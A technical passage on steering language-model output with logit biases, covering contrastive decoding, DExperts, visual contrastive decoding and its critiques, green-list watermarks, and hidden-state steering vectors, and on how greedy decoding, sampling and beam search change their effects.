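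The number of candidates adapts to the expert's confidence. If the top token has probability p, the others have a total probability of 1 − p. Each needs at least βp to pass, so at most (1 − p) / (βp) of them can. With β at 0.1, that allows no other candidates when p is 0.99, up to 10 when it is 0.5, and up to 990 when it is 0.01.

Li and colleagues also tested what happens without the constraint. They used GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, as the expert and measured how closely the generated texts resembled human ones with MAUVE, where higher is better and 1 is the maximum. Coherence is a measure of how similar the continuation is in meaning to the prompt. The results for encyclopedia articles, alongside those for the unsteered expert, were:

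| Method | MAUVE | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, greedy decoding | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Unsteered, top-p of 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Steered with constraint, beam search | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Steered with constraint, sampling | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Steered without constraint, beam search | 0.01 | 0.23 |

Without the constraint, perplexity rose from 17.77 to about 200,000, roughly four times the perplexity of guessing uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary. A diversity score based on repeated phrases rose to its maximum of 1.0, because nonsensical text rarely repeats phrases. This failure doesn't require sampling, since beam search makes no random draws. It searches for the highest total score, and absurd tokens scored highest here.

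The table also includes one of the few comparisons of the same steering under two decoding methods. With the constraint in place, sampling produced somewhat worse text than beam search, with a perplexity of 18.48, but the nonsense did not return. In a separate comparison, human raters found the beam-search text more coherent 53.5 percent of the time and the sampled text more coherent 42.4 percent of the time.

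The benefit of steering differed much more. MAUVE rose from 0.05 to 0.92 when steered beam search replaced greedy decoding, but fell slightly, from 0.87 to 0.85, when steered sampling replaced top-p. Coherence improved in both cases. Steering probably helped MAUVE more in the greedy case because the contrast reduces repetition, which is the main weakness of greedy text and much less common in sampled text. However, steering wasn't the only change, since beam search differs from greedy decoding and the constraint admits different tokens from top-p.

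A cutoff can't make up for a poor steering signal. When Li and colleagues used a trigram model as the amateur, MAUVE was only 0.73. They attribute the low score to the trigram model making mistakes too crude to resemble the expert's.

The cutoff also doesn't limit how often the program picks a weak candidate. In the earlier invented step, D has a probability of 0.06 and passes the cutoff. A bias of 3 on D would raise its chance of being picked from about 6 to 57 percent. If D is just an unusual word, the text will overuse it. If D looks plausible but is wrong in context, more than half the draws will be errors.

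### DExperts

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) also filters before steering. It applies top-k or top-p to the base model's distribution and sets the logits of the tokens this removes to minus infinity. It then adds the difference between an expert's and an anti-expert's logits, multiplied by the strength α, and samples from the result without truncating it again. Steering can't bring a removed token back, because its logit stays at minus infinity whatever the expert and anti-expert contribute.

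The figures for "NetMessage" illustrate what the filter prevents. Suppose an expert gave some absurd token 37,500 times the probability that an anti-expert gave it, the same ratio as for "NetMessage". At an α of 2, the strength that Liu and colleagues used against toxic text, steering would multiply the token's weight by 37,500 squared, or about 1.4 billion. A probability of three in a billion would become a weight of 4.2, more than eight times the weight of a token with a probability of 0.5 to which the expert and anti-expert assign equal probabilities.

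With the filter, the method worked under sampling. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large with a top-p of 0.9, using 10,000 harmless prompts and 25 continuations of each. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 52.0 to 12.8 percent. Perplexity rose from 25.45 to 32.41, but human raters found the steered text as fluent as the original. On neutral prompts in a second task, a stronger α of 3.2 raised the share of continuations with a positive tone from 50 to 94 percent, while perplexity rose from 29.28 to 45.83.

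They also steered GPT-3 Ada, an OpenAI model they could reach only through an online service. It returned probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens, so the program could not change or draw any others. The chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 51.5 to 11.1 percent, about as much as with GPT-2.

The toxicity experiments on GPT-2 used texts of at most 20 tokens, so an occasional odd token could easily have gone unnoticed.

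### Boosting half of the top hundred

An and colleagues' method, SWAI, needs no extra models because its bias comes from their table of token scores. At each step, it adds a bias of δ = 1.5 to the better-scoring half of the base model's 100 most probable tokens.

Dividing each word's score by its statistical error guards against the rare-token errors that affected Cohen and colleagues' learned list. Suppose a word appears 200 times in 100,000 tokens of elementary text and 50 times in 200,000 tokens of harder text. Its odds are about eight times higher in the elementary text, and its score after the division is about 13. A rarer word that appears four times in the elementary text and once in the harder text has nearly the same odds ratio, but its divided score is below 2.

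The program always boosts half the candidates, so at steps where fewer than 50 have any measured link to the target style, it fills the remaining places with whatever ranks next. On the reading-level task, 14 to 19 percent of the boosted tokens didn't appear in the score table, compared with 28 to 36 percent on the politeness task. On either task, no more than 2.4 percent of the boosted tokens were linked to the wrong style.

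Limiting the bias to the top 100 tokens didn't prevent oversteering, since accuracy on the reading-level task fell once δ rose above 1.5. An and colleagues describe a gradual decline rather than a sharp collapse.

Shuffling the scores among the tokens, with everything else unchanged, lowered accuracy by 28 to 46 percentage points for reading level and by 25 to 36 for politeness. Using the table for the wrong class lowered accuracy even more. When the advanced table replaced the elementary one, accuracy on elementary texts fell from 91.7 to 9.5 percent. The steering clearly comes from the scores, but these tests don't show whether the top-100 limit protects the text, because the limit stayed the same throughout.

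Three human raters identified the intended reading level for 78 percent of elementary texts, 63 percent of intermediate texts and 73 percent of advanced texts, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The raters' individual percentages suggest that each saw only 17 texts per level. They judged reading level, not coherence, so their answers support the claim that steering changed the reading level but provide little evidence about the quality of the text.

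The perplexity results are also inconclusive. Perplexity rose on one task and fell on the other for the 8-billion-parameter model, but it fell on both for a 1-billion-parameter model, from 13.49 to 12.48 for reading level and from 38.81 to 31.85 for politeness.

One of the sample texts shows a problem that neither measure would necessarily catch. In an elementary-level article about the Amazon, the model writes that rainforests don't exist only in Africa, then continues, "There are other rainforests in other parts of Africa." An and colleagues list "other" among the words that the bias promoted in this article. Every word is plausible in context, but the two sentences contradict each other. The base model might have made the same mistake without the bias, but a filter that examines one token at a time can't prevent it.

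The main results come from a single sampling setting, which penalized repeated phrases. They don't show whether a δ of 1.5 would also suit greedy decoding or a higher temperature.

SWAI's limit also differs from the constraint in contrastive decoding because it restricts only the bias. Tokens outside the top 100 keep their original logits, and only top-p can remove them. When the model is confident, even the top 100 includes very unlikely tokens. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.90, the other 99 share the remaining 0.10 equally, and the top token isn't in the boosted half. Without a bias, SWAI's temperature of 0.8 and top-p of 0.95 leave only the top token. If the program adds the bias before both steps, about 18 of the boosted tokens also remain, each with a base probability of about 0.001, and sampling draws one of them 2.4 percent of the time. The contrastive decoding constraint,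 with β at 0.1, would have excluded all 99.

### Fixed, relative and entropy-based limits

Fixed limits such as the top 100 and relative ones such as the plausibility constraint both determine which tokens are eligible. A program can also decide at which steps to steer at all by measuring the entropy of the distribution:

H = −Σ p(v) · ln p(v)

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. An entropy-based limit switches the bias off wherever entropy is below a threshold.

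The earlier example with a thousand unsuitable tokens makes the differences visible. Two suitable tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.399, the unsuitable ones have a millionth each, and the developer has boosted all thousand, now with a δ of 5. The entropy at this step is about 0.69. For the fixed and relative limits, these illustrative figures assume that the program also draws only from the candidates:

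| Limit | Unsuitable tokens with the bias | Chance of one at one step | Chance of at least one in 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 13% | over 99.9% |
| Top 100 | 98 | 1.4% | 94% |
| At least a tenth of the top probability | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Bias only if H is above 0.5 | 1,000 | 13% | over 99.9% |
| Bias only if H is above 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 18% |

The top-100 limit helps, but not enough for such a strong bias. At SWAI's δ of 1.5, the chance of drawing an unsuitable token within 200 tokens would be about 8 percent. That is lower than the 18 percent for unbiased sampling without a limit, because the limit excludes the other 902 unsuitable tokens.

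The entropy limit depends entirely on its threshold, since entropy measures the model's uncertainty but doesn't show which tokens are plausible. Entropy is high at the start of a story because many openings would work. The bias would then act on good and absurd tokens alike, so a developer would still need to filter the tokens themselves.

Recent experiments on reasoning give qualified support for limiting a bias to certain steps. Yu, So and Park (*LoopCD*, 2026) studied looped language models, which pass their internal state through the same layers several times before choosing a token. They subtracted a fraction of an earlier pass's log probabilities from those of the final pass, and kept the plausibility constraint to avoid promoting implausible tokens. This raised one model's accuracy on a set of grade-school math problems from 33.2 to 36.4 percent.

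Applying the correction only to "hard" tokens, those on which the model's confidence dropped between passes, gave 35.7 percent accuracy and kept most of the full gain. These tokens tend to have high entropy and made up about 11 percent of the text. Correcting only the other 89 percent gave 34.7 percent accuracy, so skipping those tokens also lost some of the gain.

For comparison, Yu and colleagues tested MTI, a method that steers only at high-entropy steps, and reported that it needs a carefully chosen threshold. With another looped model, MTI raised accuracy on 500 harder math problems from 50.2 to 54.2 percent under lenient marking but lowered it from 34.6 to 22.6 percent under strict marking. This result doesn't show how much of that drop came from the entropy rule, because MTI also uses a different steering signal.

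Any limit based on the model's probabilities can exclude a token that the developer wants. *PromptCD* (Bi, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Llama model, in a test of whether the model would follow false information over its own knowledge. The wanted answer was "English", but the model preferred "French". Without the false information, "English" ranked fourth, about 7.1 logits behind. A top-100 limit would keep "English", but the constraint with β at 0.1 allows a gap of only 2.3 logits and would remove that token.

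After Bi and colleagues supplied the information in a prompt and told the model to rely on it, the gap between "French" and "English" shrank to 0.5 logits. Greedy decoding still picked "French", but "English" would now pass the constraint, and a bias of 0.6 would make it the greedy choice.

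## Do plausibility limits keep the steering or only make sampling greedy?

A plausibility limit can make sampled output more accurate even without steering, because it excludes the least likely tokens. Researchers who compare steered sampling under such a limit with plain sampling may therefore credit the steering with a gain that came from the limit. Two studies of image-and-text models argue that this happened with a popular form of steering. Their evidence is strong for one version of the method and weaker for others.

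### Steering with a degraded image

Models that describe images sometimes mention objects that aren't there. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, proposed visual contrastive decoding (VCD) as a remedy. At each step, the program runs the model on the image and again on a copy covered in random noise. The noise makes the model rely more on what is usual. In one example, it makes a black banana more likely to come out as "yellow" or "green". The program then computes

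z′(v) = z(v) + α · (z(v) − z_noisy(v))

The bias on a token is α times the difference between its logits for the clean and the noisy image. Leng and colleagues set α to 1 and applied the plausibility constraint to the clean-image probabilities, with β at 0.1.

Their main test, POPE, asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and "Yes" is correct half the time. With plain sampling, VCD raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, an open model, from 83.3 to 87.7 percent on the easiest questions. An additional experiment used other decoding methods:

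| Decoding method | Without VCD | With VCD | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1% | 88.5% | 1.4 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 84.9% | 87.8% | 2.9 |
| Top-k, k = 50, T = 1 | 83.0% | 87.5% | 4.5 |
| Top-k, k = 50, T = 1.5 | 79.3% | 87.0% | 7.7 |

VCD narrows the accuracy gap between the best and worst decoding methods from 7.8 points to 1.5. Most of its 7.7-point gain at a temperature of 1.5 therefore comes from avoiding errors that greedy decoding also avoids.

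Leng and colleagues also varied β on a set of questions about the existence, number, position and color of objects. The total score was 565 under plain sampling and 577 with the contrast but no constraint, a difference well within the variation between runs. Setting β to 0.1 raised the score to 592, and setting it to 0.5 raised it to 635. They took this as support for combining the two steps. But every run with the constraint also used the contrast, so the comparison can't show how much the constraint would have achieved alone.

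### Yes-or-no questions

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) applied the plausibility constraint without the contrastive step. In their example, a model is asked "Is there a cell phone in the image?" and gives the correct answer, "No", a probability of 91.2 percent and "Yes" 8.8 percent. Greedy decoding always answers correctly, while sampling is wrong 8.8 percent of the time. Setting β to 0.1 puts the cutoff at a tenth of the top probability, or 9.12 percent. This removes "Yes", so sampling gives the same answer as greedy decoding.

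The same thing happens whenever the top token's probability exceeds 1 / (1 + β), or about 91 percent for a β of 0.1. All the other tokens together then have less than a tenth of its probability, so none can pass, and no bias can change the output at that step. Li and colleagues, who introduced the constraint, noted that the contrast also has no effect when only one candidate remains.

When the model is less certain, the constraint may do nothing. If "Yes" had a probability of 20 percent and "No" 80 percent, both would pass, and sampling would still answer "Yes" a fifth of the time. The constraint should therefore recover only part of greedy decoding's advantage on POPE, and the results of Yin and colleagues fit this. These are the accuracies of LLaVA-v1.5-7B on photographs from COCO, a standard collection, in percent:

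| Absent objects in the questions | Sampling | Constraint alone | Constraint and VCD | Greedy | Greedy and VCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 83.6 | 85.4 | 87.8 | 87.1 | 88.6 |
| Common objects | 82.4 | 84.1 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| Objects that often appear with those shown | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.1 | 83.6 | 81.9 |

The plausibility constraint closes about half the gap between sampling and greedy decoding. On GQA, another image collection, it closes only 19 to 29 percent of the gap for the same model. At least for questions where the model is unsure, Yin and colleagues overstate the effect when they say the constraint reduces sampling to greedy search. They also report a gain on GQA of about 2.5 percent, but their table shows gains of 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points.

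Their broader criticism doesn't depend on that claim. On GQA, the constraint alone accounts for 1.6 points of VCD's 2.8-point gain over sampling on the easiest question set, and for nearly all of the gain on the other two.

On COCO, VCD scores 2.4 and 1.7 points higher than the constraint alone on the first two sets of questions and 0.7 points lower on the third. Yin and colleagues trace this pattern to a general shift towards "Yes". The model answers "Yes" less often when noise hides the objects, so subtracting the noisy logits favours "Yes" for the clean image. This helps on the first set, where half the answers should be "Yes" but the unsteered model answers "Yes" about 40 percent of the time. On the third set, VCD raises the share of "Yes" answers past half, to 53 percent, and accuracy falls.

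To test this explanation, they built two methods that don't use a degraded image. Asking the model to answer "Yes" if possible gave 87.6 percent on the first set under greedy decoding. Changing the answer to "Yes" whenever the two probabilities were close gave 89.6 percent, one point above VCD.

Their results on MME, a broader test, also show how an unequal comparison can make steering seem to work under one decoding method and fail under another. VCD raised the perception score from 1,282 to 1,362 under sampling but lowered it from 1,475 to 1,390 under greedy decoding. However, sampling with the constraint alone scored 1,392, so VCD lowers the score under both decoding methods once both sampled versions use the same constraint.

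### Captions

A caption gives the model many more choices than a yes-or-no question. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, asked three models to describe 500 COCO images in detail, sampling at a temperature of 1. Besides VCD, they tested self-introspective decoding (SID), which creates the degraded run by keeping only the parts of the image that receive the least attention inside the model. These are the percentages of captions that mention at least one object not in the image, with β at 0.1:

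| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Constraint and VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Constraint and SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

On Qwen, the plausibility constraint alone reduces invented objects by 7.7 points. Adding VCD's contrast raises them by 5.3, leaving the 2.4-point reduction that VCD seems to produce. Adding SID's contrast instead raises them by 6.1. On InternVL, the constraint reduces invented objects by 3.8 points, and VCD's contrast reverses the entire reduction.

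On LLaVA, SID beat the constraint alone by only 1.6 points, or eight captions in 500. Greedy decoding had the fewest captions with invented objects on all three models.

The constraint recovers most of greedy decoding's advantage on Qwen and InternVL, and about half on LLaVA, but the filtered text still differs considerably from greedy text. Bendre and colleagues measured the vocabulary overlap between two answers, from 0 for no shared tokens to 1 for identical sets. On 60 open-ended questions about images, LLaVA's sampled answers had an average overlap of 0.34 with its greedy answers. The constraint raised this only to 0.41 at a β of 0.1, but to 0.97 at a β of 1, where only the top token should pass.

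When a step has several good options, the filter can improve accuracy without making the text greedy. In the earlier example with four suitable tokens, a β of 0.1 keeps all four and removes the tail. Without a bias, the sampler still picks the top token only 52 percent of the time.

That variety comes with lower scores on some tasks. A language model acting as judge scored LLaVA's answers to the same 60 questions at 56.1 for sampling alone, 56.7 for sampling with the constraint and 62.1 for greedy decoding. The constraint helped Qwen much more, raising its score from 73.9 to 80.6, compared with 83.6 for greedy decoding.

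### Replacing the contrast with noise

Besides removing the bias in the constraint-only test, Bendre and colleagues tried replacing it with random numbers. They recorded the contrast's values on LLaVA, then drew numbers from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread, keeping the constraint in place. With noise matched to VCD, 51.4 percent of captions contained an invented object, compared with 57.2 percent for VCD itself. With noise matched to SID, 51.5 percent did, almost the same as SID's 51.8 percent.

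Random numbers contain no information about the image, so SID's result doesn't require any. But the noise also beat the constraint alone, which scored 53.4. Adding independent random numbers to the logits normally makes sampling a little less predictable, so it's hard to see why it would make a caption more accurate. The most likely explanation is that results on this test vary by about two points by chance. If so, SID's 1.6-point lead over the constraint is little evidence that its contrast helps.

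It is also unclear from the description of the noise test, in which the program draws noise independently at each step, whether each token gets its own value. If all tokens received the same value at a given step, the softmax would cancel it, and the test would repeat the constraint-only experiment.

### Does the contrast contain a useful signal?

Bendre and colleagues looked for a signal in 9,000 POPE questions, using LLaVA with greedy decoding. Accuracy was 85.5 percent without steering, 85.0 with VCD and 85.9 with SID. A fixed bias of about 0.85 in favour of "Yes" gave 86.9. They chose that value by trying many on the same questions, which gives it a small advantage. But replacing VCD's separate shift for each question with the average shift, 1.23, required no such search and still gave 86.5. On this test, a fixed bias outperformed shifts that depended on the image, because the model's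 main fault was saying "Yes" too rarely.

They also examined whether the contrast pushes down wrong "Yes" answers more than correct ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one correct answer, VCD did so 52 percent of the time and SID 69 percent, where 50 percent is chance. SID separates the two kinds of answer to some extent, but it raises both, by 1.6 and 3.1 logits on average, so it also strengthens many of the wrong answers.

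In the captions, Bendre and colleagues recorded the bias on object words among the ten highest-scoring candidates at each step. These are the average values:

| Model | VCD, real objects | VCD, invented objects | SID, real objects | SID, invented objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | +0.06 | +0.02 | +0.51 | −0.19 |
| Qwen | −0.33 | −0.25 | +0.57 | +0.23 |
| InternVL | −0.03 | −0.02 | +1.08 | +0.43 |

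They concluded that the contrast doesn't distinguish real objects from invented ones, since it usually shifts the logits of both in the same direction. But the direction matters less than they suggest when several words compete for the same place, because only the differences between biases affect the probabilities. On average, SID raises the logits of real objects relative to invented ones by 0.70, 0.34 and 0.66 on the three models, which would multiply their odds against invented ones by between 1.4 and 2. VCD shows almost no difference. These averages combine words from different steps, so they are only a rough guide to how the bias affects any one choice.

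Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, compared competing words at the same step. They showed models 2,000 images, each with five possible objects of which one was present, and recorded the logits before any filtering. They then calculated how much the contrast raised the correct object relative to the average of the wrong ones. The accuracy figures come from sampling at a temperature of 1:

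| Method on LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Average advantage for the correct object | Questions with an advantage | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | −0.03 | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| SID | +1.28 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | +3.25 | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

AvisC degrades the image by keeping only the parts that receive unusually high attention. It raises the logits of both correct and wrong objects, but raises the correct ones more. Tripling the strength of the contrast improves AvisC but harms SID. At the lower strength, SID corrected 288 answers but made 81 correct ones wrong.

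These findings support the criticism of VCD but count against rejecting all contrastive methods. Chen and colleagues don't reject the concern about filtering. In a separate experiment, they left the contrast on and found that adding the constraint reduced invented objects for all four methods they tested.

The contrast can still produce a positive advantage in their measure without adding any information. Suppose the degraded run gave every object the same logit. With α at 1, the contrast would then double the differences between the original logits, as a temperature of 0.5 does. The correct object would gain whenever the model already preferred it. Sampling would become more accurate, but greedy decoding would give the same answers as before. Testing SID and AvisC with greedy decoding on these questions would help rule this out.

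Even if the contrast helps the model choose the right object words, it may not improve the whole caption, because it changes other words too. Chen and colleagues found that five contrastive methods all made captions more descriptive. They then had LLaVA continue 120 captions after either a neutral passage or one full of adjectives, with no new objects named in either. LLaVA invented objects in 20 percent of continuations after the neutral passage and 32 percent after the descriptive one. This could help explain why SID favours real objects in individual choices yet adds errors to Qwen's captions.

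The dispute hasn't removed contrastive decoding from general recommendations. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues describe it as effective against invented objects.

### Separating the bias from the cutoff

A steered model that samples needs to outperform two unsteered versions of itself, one that uses greedy decoding and one that samples with the same truncation. The first comparison shows whether steering achieves more than the simplest way of avoiding unlikely tokens, and the second isolates the effect of the bias. Since a contrast can also sharpen the distribution, a third unsteered version should sample at a lower temperature.

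Greedy decoding is hard to beat on POPE and the caption tests because they reward accuracy. The caption score counts errors and gives no credit for variety or interesting detail. It also covers only 80 kinds of object, so it misses some objects that the model invents.

A story has no single correct next word, and greedy decoding often produces repetitive prose. A method that scored below greedy decoding on captions could therefore still be useful for stories. It would still need to be compared with truncation alone, since truncation can improve a story without any steering.

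Results from text-only steering show that a limited bias can do more than make sampling greedy. The method from An and colleagues lost much of its accuracy when they shuffled its token scores, so the gain depended on which tokens received the bias. The similar random-noise test for images had the opposite result.

The evidence for contrastive decoding in text is less direct. In Li and colleagues' test on encyclopedia articles, sampling with both the contrast and the constraint scored higher for coherence than either unsteered top-p sampling or unsteered greedy decoding. If the constraint only moved sampling towards greedy decoding, the score should fall between those two. The higher score suggests that the contrast contributed something, but measuring how much would require a run with the constraint alone.

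## Do watermarks and hidden-state steering also depend on the decoding method?

A watermark adds a logit bias to a random part of the vocabulary, and its effect depends on the decoding method. In two experiments, beam search gave a better balance between detection and text quality than random sampling. Hidden-state steering adds a vector to a model's internal activations, which changes the logits of nearly all tokens. Tests of this steering at different temperatures have given mixed results.

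### How a watermark works

Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermarking scheme seeds a random number generator with the previous token and uses it to split the vocabulary into a "green" list, which contains a fraction γ of all tokens, and a "red" list. It then adds δ to the logit of every green token and picks the next token as usual.

Anyone who knows the rule can recreate the lists without running the model. A detector counts the green tokens in a text of T tokens and computes

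z = (green tokens − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Ordinary text contains about γT green tokens, so its z is close to zero. If half the vocabulary is green and the text has 200 tokens, a z of 4 requires about 128 green tokens. About 3 in 100,000 ordinary texts reach that score. The average of 159.5 green tokens reported earlier for a δ of 2 gives a z of 8.4.

The green list mixes good and bad continuations, unlike a list of words that a developer has chosen for their meaning. This limits the damage at steps with many good options. The following illustrative figures assume a δ of 2 and a tail of unsuitable tokens with a total probability of 3 percent, half of it green:

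| Where the other 97 percent lies | Green share, without and with bias | Tail's share with bias |
|---|---|---|
| Many suitable tokens, half of them green | 50%, 88% | 3.0% |
| One suitable token, which is green | 98.5%, 99.8% | 1.7% |
| One suitable token, which is red | 1.5%, 10% | 11.5% |

In the first row, the bias raises half the suitable tokens and half the tail by the same factor, so the tail's total probability stays the same. The text gains many green tokens without adding errors. When one token dominates, it is equally likely to be green or red. Averaged over both cases, the green share rises only from 50 to 55 percent, while the tail's share more than doubles, to 6.6 percent. Greedy decoding would still pick the dominant token in both cases.

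This explains why programmers find watermarks harder to use on code. Code's grammar often allows only one sensible next token, and *CATMark* (2025) warns that changing that token can stop a program from working. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe the bias as having almost no effect at such steps. This is true when the top token has practically all the probability, but when it has 97 percent, a δ of 2 still makes a noticeable difference under sampling.

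A measure called spike entropy captures how the watermark's strength depends on the distribution:

S = Σ p(v) / (1 + m·p(v)), where m = (1 − γ)(e^δ − 1) / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ)

With half the vocabulary green and a δ of 2, m is about 0.76. S is then 0.57 when one token is certain and close to 1 when the probability is spread evenly over a large vocabulary. Kirchenbauer and colleagues prove that a sampled text contains, on average, at least

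γ·e^δ·T·S / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ)

green tokens. For 200 tokens, this lower limit runs from 100 at complete certainty, the same as without a watermark, to about 176 for an even spread. Their own texts had an average S of 0.807, which gives a limit of 142, below the 159.5 they observed.

One of their examples falls at the weak end of this range. The model had apparently memorized a sports report, and it reproduced nearly the same passage with and without the watermark. Perplexity was 1.04 with the watermark and 1.05 without it, and the detector's score was −1.13, too low to detect the watermark.

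### The bound on perplexity

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also limit how much the bias can raise the text's surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the unwatermarked model gives each chosen token. The bias multiplies a green token's probability by at most e^δ and never raises a red token's. Since a token is green with probability γ, its average probability over random green lists grows by at most the factor

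γ·e^δ + (1 − γ) = 1 + (e^δ − 1)γ

Multiplying each token's probability by its surprise and adding up the results gives the bound:

average surprise with watermark ≤ (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ) · average surprise without it

The paper calls this quantity perplexity, but it is the logarithm of perplexity as defined earlier, so the bound is looser than it looks. With half the vocabulary green, the factor is 1.86 for a δ of 1 and 4.19 for a δ of 2. For a perplexity of 3 by that earlier definition, the bound allows a rise to about 8 when δ is 1 and about 100 when δ is 2.

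The proof covers random sampling. Under greedy decoding, a green token can overtake the top token only if its logit is less than δ below the top token's, so the chosen token's surprisal is at most δ higher than that of the model's top choice at that step. With a δ of 2, perplexity can be at most 7.4 times that of the top choices in the same contexts. Sampling has no such limit on a single draw, since it can pick a green token whose logit is far below the top token's.

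### Sampling and beam search

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the watermark on OPT-1.3B with about 500 texts of roughly 200 tokens for each setting. These are the shares of texts with a z above 4 when half the vocabulary was green:

| Bias δ | Sampling | Beam search, 8 beams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% | 87.3% |
| 2 | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 100% |

The decoding method matters most when the bias is weakest. With eight-beam search, even strong watermarks raised perplexity very little, as measured with a larger model, OPT-2.7B.

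Under beam search, each green token adds δ to a partial text's score before the softmax rescales the probabilities. Beam search can therefore keep a slightly less likely word if it leads to a sentence whose natural words are green, whereas sampling can't look ahead in this way.

Two features of the experiment make beam search look somewhat better than it might in practice. Predictable text gets better perplexity scores, and beam search tends to produce predictable text even when the result is dull. The researchers also kept beam search from ending texts early, as it otherwise tends to do.

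A later test supports the advantage of beam search. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite 100 passages from Dickens, each about 200 tokens long, while adding a watermark. They tried green-list biases of 1, 2 and 4. For the green-list watermark and three other schemes, beam search improved the rewritten text at a given watermark strength. It worked best when it ranked partial texts by their watermarked probabilities rather than the original ones. The researchers counted only rewrites within 25 percent of the original length, which may have removed some of the worst failures.

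*WaterSearch* (2025) compared beam search with two other ways of using extra computation to produce several candidates, and beam search did worst. One alternative generated complete texts and chose among them. The other, the paper's own method, also varied the random seeds, so different candidates had different green lists. *WaterSearch* argues that beam search can fail to correct poor choices made early in a text. These findings are compatible with the earlier results, which compared beam search with drawing a single text.

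Yu, Liu and Li (2026) tested a new code watermark with both top-p sampling and beam search in *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*. It balanced working programs and detection better than the other watermarks they compared. A green token receives a bias only if the programming language's grammar allows it at that point, whatever its probability. Names and values get a larger bias than keywords, operators and brackets, because a program can usually work with a different variable name but not with a missing bracket. The method doesn't remove ungrammatical tokens, so sampling can still select them with their remaining probability.

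### Text quality at different temperatures

Recent measurements show that decoding settings also affect perplexity. *dgMARK* (2026) used a diffusion language model, which can fill in tokens in an order other than left to right. Under greedy decoding, a green-list bias of 1 raised perplexity from 4.03 to 4.33. Without a watermark, switching from greedy decoding to sampling raised it from 4.03 to 4.21, more than half as much as adding the bias.

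Temperature can have a far larger effect. *MarkTune* (2025) tested a watermark that developers train into the model's weights, so the program adds no logit bias during generation. The watermarked text had these scores:

| Decoding | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 3.91 | 0.94 |
| T = 0.7 | 5.04 | 0.97 |
| T = 0.7, top-p of 0.9 | 4.20 | 0.96 |
| T = 0.7, top-k of 50 | 4.98 | 0.97 |
| T = 1 | 12.36 | 0.91 |

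Perplexity more than tripled from the lowest temperature to the highest, but MAUVE was best in the middle of the range. Detection remained strong throughout, so a developer who monitored only the detector would miss the change in quality.

The damage from temperature also depends on the model. Fernandez and colleagues had Llama models write short programs with a watermark based on the Gumbel-max trick, which controls the random numbers used in sampling without changing the logits. As the temperature rose from 1.0 to 1.4, the share of working programs fell from 59 to 16 percent for the 1-billion-parameter model, from 92 to 71 percent for the 8-billion one, and only from 92 to 90 percent for the 70-billion one. The largest model was more certain of its next tokens, so the higher temperature broke few of its programs, but that certainty also made the watermark almost undetectable.

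These temperature figures don't show that the effect of a logit bias depends on temperature. Showing that would require testing the same model with and without the bias at each temperature, as in the earlier comparison of dialect steering.

### From a vector to a logit bias

Hidden-state steering changes the model's activations before the model computes its logits. A developer typically collects activations on two kinds of text, such as toxic and harmless, and uses the difference to find a vector. The program then adds a multiple of this vector to the hidden state during generation.

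The simplest case, which Sinii and colleagues used for mathematics problems, adds a vector v to the hidden state h just before the output matrix W. Ignoring the rescaling that most models apply first, the new logits are

W·(h + v) = W·h + W·v

The steering therefore adds W·v to the logits. Each token has its own row of numbers in W, and its bias is the product of that row with v. A toy model with a two-number hidden state shows what this does to a rare token. Here h is (1, 3) and v is (2, 0):

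| Token | Row in W | Logit before | Bias | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0.1, 3) | 9.1 | +0.2 | 9.3 |
| kind | (2, 1) | 5.0 | +4.0 | 9.0 |
| nasty | (−1, 1) | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| xylem | (1.8, −2) | −4.2 | +3.6 | −0.6 |

The vector promotes "kind" over "nasty", as the developer wanted. But "xylem" has a similar first number in its row, so its odds relative to "the" rise thirtyfold. Greedy decoding picks "the" before and after steering. Sampling picks "kind" about 43 percent of the time, up from 1.6 percent, while "xylem" remains very rare because its initial probability was so low.

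In a real model, the developer can't set each of these biases separately. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers in its hidden state and 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. A vector that promotes a few wanted words will also change almost every other logit.

Even if these side effects average to zero, they can make the tail more likely. Suppose tokens holding half the tail's weight get a bias of 2 and the rest get a bias of −2, while the top token's logit stays the same. The first half's weight is multiplied by 7.4 and the second half's by 0.14, so the tail's total weight is about 3.8 times what it was. The total grows because the softmax exponentiates logits, so raising a logit by 2 adds more weight than lowering it by 2 removes. This is the group effect described earlier, and it could again leave the output of greedy decoding unchanged.

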